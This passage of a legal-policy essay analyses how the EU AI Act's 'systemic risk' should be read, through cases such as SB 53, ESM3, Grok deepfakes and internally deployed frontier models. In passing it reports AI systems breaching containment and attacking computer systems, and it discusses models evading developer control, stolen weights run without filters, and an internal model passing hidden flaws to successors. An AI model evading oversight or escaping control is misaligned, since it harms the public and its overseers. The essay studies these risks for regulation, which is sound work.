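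The evidence on cyber attacks is stronger, although much of it measures what a model can do alone rather than how much it helps a person. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had seven models attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. On the same computing budget, a model from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. The best single run reached 22 steps. Increasing the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the operator. A simulated network is easier to attack than one with people defending it, so these results do not directly predict success in real attacks. But newer models did what older ones could not, as the capability reading predicts.

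*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three research and advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that systemic risk had changed drastically during 2026 because the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities. They also pointed to loss-of-control incidents in which AI systems had attacked European computer systems. Neither argument depended on how many people used the models.

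### California's narrower definition

California wrote the capability reading into law in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which regulates "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

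The law's single-incident requirement excludes the slow, cumulative harms at the centre of the reach reading, such as biased hiring or drifting public opinion, however widespread. The law also excludes information that a model provides if people can find much the same thing elsewhere, so its definition includes a simple version of uplift. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is a test of the company's size rather than the size of the model's audience.

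SB 53 covers much of the same ground as three of the Code's four specified risks but omits the fourth, manipulation. The comparison can support either side of the European debate. It shows that others share the priorities of the Code's drafters. It also shows that the EU's legislators chose much wider language than they needed for catastrophes alone, since their definition includes reach, fundamental rights and "society as a whole".

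### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026), providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

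The debate then centred on the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In September a Commission spokesperson told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) described this threat as new in connection with specific incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The Act's panel of independent scientists contributed questions. The open letter that Russell joined urged the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

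These first steps follow the reading of systemic risk as dangerous capability, though they may reflect the year's events more than a settled view of the law. The panel has begun work on all four risks specified in the Code, but it groups harmful manipulation with "socio-technical risks", a phrase broad enough to include the effects of wide use.

In late July 2026 the official text still set the compute presumption at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a change since. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 and gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory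 threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. Unless many providers contest the systemic-risk label successfully, it will spread to models well behind the leaders, contrary to what the Code's chairs had assumed.

The Commission also does not appear to have designated any model because of its reach, so its power to designate a popular model far from the frontier on that basis remains untested.

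## Where the two readings give different answers

A frontier model with hundreds of millions of users has systemic risk on either reading. The readings disagree about models that are either popular or advanced, but not both. For those models, much depends on the requirement in Article 3(65) that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities.

### What "specific to" requires

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three interpretations. The narrowest requires a risk that only the most advanced models pose. This would exclude even the dangers that most worry people who read systemic risk as dangerous capability, since older models can already give some help with bioterrorism. The broadest requires only a capability that the most advanced models have, even if older ones share it.

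The intermediate reading requires the risk from a frontier model to be significantly higher than the risk from older models. If an old chatbot helps a would-be attacker slightly and a frontier model helps a great deal, the risk from the frontier model qualifies. A risk is excluded if it is about the same for both models, however serious it is.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broadest interpretation as law, but they conclude that the comparison of levels prevails. The comparison fits the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity. It also fits recital 110, where systemic risks "increase with" capability and so seem to be a matter of degree. The broadest interpretation is also hard to reconcile with Article 51, which identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and a very high compute threshold. Neither would make much sense if ordinary text generation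 were enough to qualify. Hacker and colleagues add that the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines both assume more advanced capabilities, though a court could disregard both. A regulator applying the comparison would still have to decide which older models to compare with and how much higher counts as "significantly" higher.

Hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, are a useful test because they become rarer as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are now very old, but the decline matters more here than the exact rates. If frontier models hallucinate less than weaker ones, the risk hardly seems specific to them.

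A better model could do more harm through false statements even if it makes fewer of them. A false statement does harm only if someone acts on it, and a better model may phrase its errors more convincingly or attach plausible sources. In an invented example, an old model gives 40 wrong answers out of 100 and readers act on a tenth of them, so four do harm. A new model gives only ten wrong answers, but readers act on half of them, so five do harm. Hacker and colleagues describe this possibility as narrow at best.

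A regulator could instead count false statements across all users. By that measure, a popular frontier model would do worse than an obscure old one, but only because more people use it. An old model with as many users would do worse still. Hallucinations are therefore a systemic risk on the reach reading but probably not on the capability reading. The Code nevertheless lists them among the tendencies that providers should consider.

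### Whether user numbers matter to catastrophic misuse

Capability readers tend to treat the number of users as irrelevant to catastrophe, which is not quite right. As an illustration, suppose each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting serious misuse and succeeding. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of users, the chance of at least one case is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

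For the same model, this comes to 0.1% with 1,000 users, about 9.5% with 100,000, and about 63% with a million.

Capability also enters the formula, because a user's chance of causing a disaster is the chance that they try multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they try. A more capable model raises the chance of success, and making success ten times more likely has almost exactly the same effect as having ten times as many users. But a model that gives no useful help adds no danger, however many users it has. People who take systemic risk to mean dangerous capability read recital 110 in a similar way, with capability creating the danger and reach multiplying it.

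But the formula assumes that dangerous people are spread evenly among a model's users, and the most dangerous people probably are not. A determined attacker looks for whichever model is most useful, as Google argued to the Act's negotiators in 2023. Suppose ten groups in the world would attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success. If all ten can get access to the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.6%, whether the model has a thousand other users or a hundred million.

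The formula also fails when a model is stolen. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the provider's filters and never appears in the provider's user count. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, the cybersecurity duty is meant to prevent theft and misuse. Röttger and colleagues exclude people who run a model privately from their measure of reach, because there are too few of them to affect a total in the millions. That is sensible for measuring how widely a bias spreads, but it could leave out someone who uses a stolen model for an attack.

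The formula does not account for a model that acts harmfully without anyone asking it to. In that case, the danger depends on what the model can do, which tools and permissions it has, and how many copies are running. A developer with a few hundred staff could run thousands of copies.

Reach can also matter more because users don't always act independently. If one user finds a way around a model's safeguards and posts it online, everyone's chance of success rises, and a popular model has more people looking for such workarounds. User numbers therefore matter a good deal for opportunistic misuse but much less for misuse by rare, skilled attackers, who are the main concern of the capability reading.

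### Whether wide use alone can be catastrophic

Röttger and colleagues do not think that reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Two accounts of long-term risk appear to contradict them.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, who is also one of Hacker's co-authors, compares two routes to human extinction or irreversible collapse. In the "decisive" scenario, an extremely powerful AI causes one abrupt disaster. In the "accumulative" scenario, smaller disruptions interact over years and weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust, until a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one weakened system to the next.

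Many of these disruptions are harms that worry people who take systemic risk to mean wide societal impact, such as misinformation, discrimination, surveillance and job loss. But Kasirzadeh's list also includes cyberattacks and armed drones, so dangerous capability also contributes to the accumulative scenario. Kasirzadeh does not say how much damage would be too much, which makes the hypothesis hard to test.

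Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that current trends and incentives might be enough to make people lose their influence over society's main systems, without any single transformative advance in AI or any openly hostile AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version of this, in which widely used, capable AI displaces workers until people can no longer afford what they need to survive.

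Both accounts involve more than wide use of AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both, points out that gradual scenarios like these assume, openly or not, that AI keeps improving without interruption. A society that used today's chatbots much more but never got better ones might not reach the same outcome.

The harm is also very hard to attribute to one model. If one company withdrew its model, its customers would presumably switch to a competitor's and the trend would continue. *Dimensional Characterization* describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it, and concludes that much of the work of managing it would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs. Article 55 places its duties on the provider of a particular model, who can do little about how society does these things.

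Röttger and colleagues considered the biases of particular models and set aside both AI in general and models in critical settings, so they and Kulveit's group could both be right. The denial by Röttger and colleagues would be harder to defend if hospitals, banks and governments all came to rely on one dominant model, because a single flaw could then disrupt them all at once.

### Four test cases

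The table sets out how each reading classifies four cases, and how the law probably treats them now.

| Case | Reach reading | Capability reading | Present law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, popular chatbot behind the frontier | Systemic | Not systemic | Covered only if the Commission designates it |
| ESM3, a specialist biology model | Not systemic, unless widely used | Depends on whether "capability" means danger or the frontier | Probably outside the rules |
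| Sexual deepfakes made with Grok | Systemic | Probably not systemic | Separate ban, plus the DSA |
| Frontier model used only by its developer | Not systemic | Systemic | Unsettled |

The two readings differ most clearly on the chatbot. Its bias is no worse than a frontier model's, so it fails the comparison of levels. The Commission would have to rely on its untested power to designate a model because its impact is "equivalent".

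Designation might do little about risks from reach. Röttger and colleagues checked whether the duties in the Code's third draft would help with these risks and found that most were general enough to do so. A provider's report on its model could cover bias as well as dangerous capabilities, though protection against theft would be largely irrelevant to these risks. Under the final Code, however, the provider could argue that the bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities and so is not a systemic risk. The November 2023 draft of the Act had the same flaw.

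Röttger and colleagues also give reasons to be cautious about a test based only on reach. It would burden more providers, might distract from frontier dangers, and would require a regulator with expertise in social effects as well as security. They do not say whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

### ESM3, a specialist biology model

ESM3 is an AI model that designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the larger ones are available only through an online service with safety filters.

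In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. Other researchers doubt that such tools add much danger, since an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory.

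Even if ESM3 is dangerous, the Act probably does not cover it, because only a *general-purpose* model can have systemic risk under the Act. The Act requires "significant generality" but does not say whether a wide range of tasks within biology is enough. Recital 98 supports counting ESM3 as general-purpose, because it says that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. The Commission's guidelines weigh against it, because they use as criteria training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, and they give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside.

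Qureshi and colleagues report that even the smallest version passes the compute test, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but this is doubtful. Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter for each token (a small unit of training data), so a model of this size trained on the reported 771 billion tokens would need only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version.

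ESM3 shows that the capability reading contains two ideas. If the concern is danger, the rules should cover a tool that helps to design a pathogen, even if it cannot write a sentence. If the concern is the frontier of general-purpose AI, which Article 3(64) uses to define high-impact capabilities, ESM3 does not qualify. The legislators seem to have considered such models, since Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output.

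The quickest remedy Qureshi and colleagues propose is for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" broadly, designate ESM3, and revise its guidelines to match. Legislators could go further and allow the systemic-risk label for models that are not general-purpose, or control biological models through export and biotechnology law. An amendment would be slower but legally more secure, because a court might well refuse to classify a protein model as general-purpose.

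### Sexual deepfakes made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale. Hacker and colleagues call this a "nearly perfect example" of the harm that can come from combining a model with a platform, since X supplied both the tool and the audience. The harm is plainly systemic on the reach reading. But they also note that image models well behind the frontier can make such pictures, so it is hard to call the risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Someone who favors the capability reading might argue that better models make more convincing fakes, but crude fakes can already ruin someone's life.

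EU legislators dealt with the problem outside the systemic-risk rules by adding two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, one on non-consensual intimate material and one on child sexual abuse material. The prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out that they cover AI systems intended to make such material, as well as systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce it because their providers have not taken reasonable safety measures.

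The recitals give "widespread use" of these systems as a reason for the change, but the ban has no threshold for users or training compute, so an app with ten customers can break it. This supports the capability reader's argument that narrower rules can deal with harms from widely used systems, and more firmly than a duty to assess and mitigate can.

The timing of the ban supports the other side. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from another law firm, Cuatrecasas, records that the Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban and that the Council and Parliament added it in 2026, when the harm was already widespread. A broad duty to look for systemic risks is supposed to find problems that legislators have not yet named.

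### A frontier model used only inside its developer

A developer can use a frontier model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The model might have only a few thousand users, all of them staff, but it could still escape its developer's control, be stolen, or pass a hidden flaw to the models it helps to train.

The Act's duties begin before release if the provider will later place the model on the EU market. The legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated 2026) calls it an open question whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

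The wording of Article 2 suggests that the EU AI Act does not cover a general-purpose model that a company uses only internally. The Act covers AI *systems* once a company places them on the market or puts them into service, which can include the company's own use. For general-purpose *models*, it mentions only placing on the market. The definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

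Pistillo thinks the better argument is that the Act covers models used inside the laboratory that built them. To be of much use there, a model needs software, tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Otherwise the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

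Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission takes the same position in its FAQ. A model that runs part of a service for customers would therefore fall outside the exception. A model that only helps develop the next model is harder to classify, since its work may be essential to a future product but not to any current one.

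Another exemption covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets it narrowly, borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law between small-scale experiments under controlled conditions and research aimed at better products. Under this reading, a small model trained to study one safety failure would be exempt, but a model that speeds up the company's commercial research would not. The analogy is sensible, but courts don't have to accept it. The Act also applies only if there is some link to the EU, such as staff in a European office who use the system or its output, so a developer could perhaps avoid it by keeping its strongest model in California. SB 53 would apply there, and it expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

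If the Act does apply, the capability reading fits this case much better than the reach reading, because there are almost no users to count. The definition requires only that a risk *can* spread along the value chain, recital 110 mentions the risks of models training other models, and the Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

### Systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty

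Carey offers a third view, that "systemic risk" mainly stands in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models will do. Legislators had to act before anyone knew which harms would appear, and the law reflects that uncertainty. Carey still wants these models regulated but thinks the term is poorly suited to that purpose.

Carey expects three bad consequences. The uncertainty will become permanent, because the law measures each new model against past ones and has to change as models change. Model developers will get to decide much of what "systemic risk" means, and will favour risks they can measure over threats to fundamental rights. And the law attaches systemic risk to models, although the harm happens in the systems built on them, many of which are only lightly regulated.

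Carey uses an example from fishing to show how law can entrench uncertain science. The EU regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned whether catching the large fish was any better, since those were the most likely to produce large offspring.

This is a persuasive account of how the definition came about. It explains why the legislators named so many different harms and why the text can support either reading. The Grok case also supports the worry about systems, since the legislators eventually had to regulate the system directly.

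But the thresholds do exclude models, including most popular chatbots behind the frontier, so Carey goes too far in calling them "empty". Carey was also working from the Code's third draft. The final version requires providers to always assess four named risks, and the Commission can now enforce the Act's duties. Developers therefore have less freedom than Carey feared, although they keep a good deal of it over discrimination and other threats to rights. For ESM3 and internal models, the main obstacle is uncertainty about what "general-purpose" and "placing on the market" mean, rather than about systemic risk.

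Carey's view also favors the dangerous-capability reading. If the label is meant to single out models whose effects nobody can yet predict, it belongs on new frontier models, including those their developers haven't released. A mediocre chatbot that millions of people have used for years may do more harm, but regulators can study that harm directly and write rules for it.
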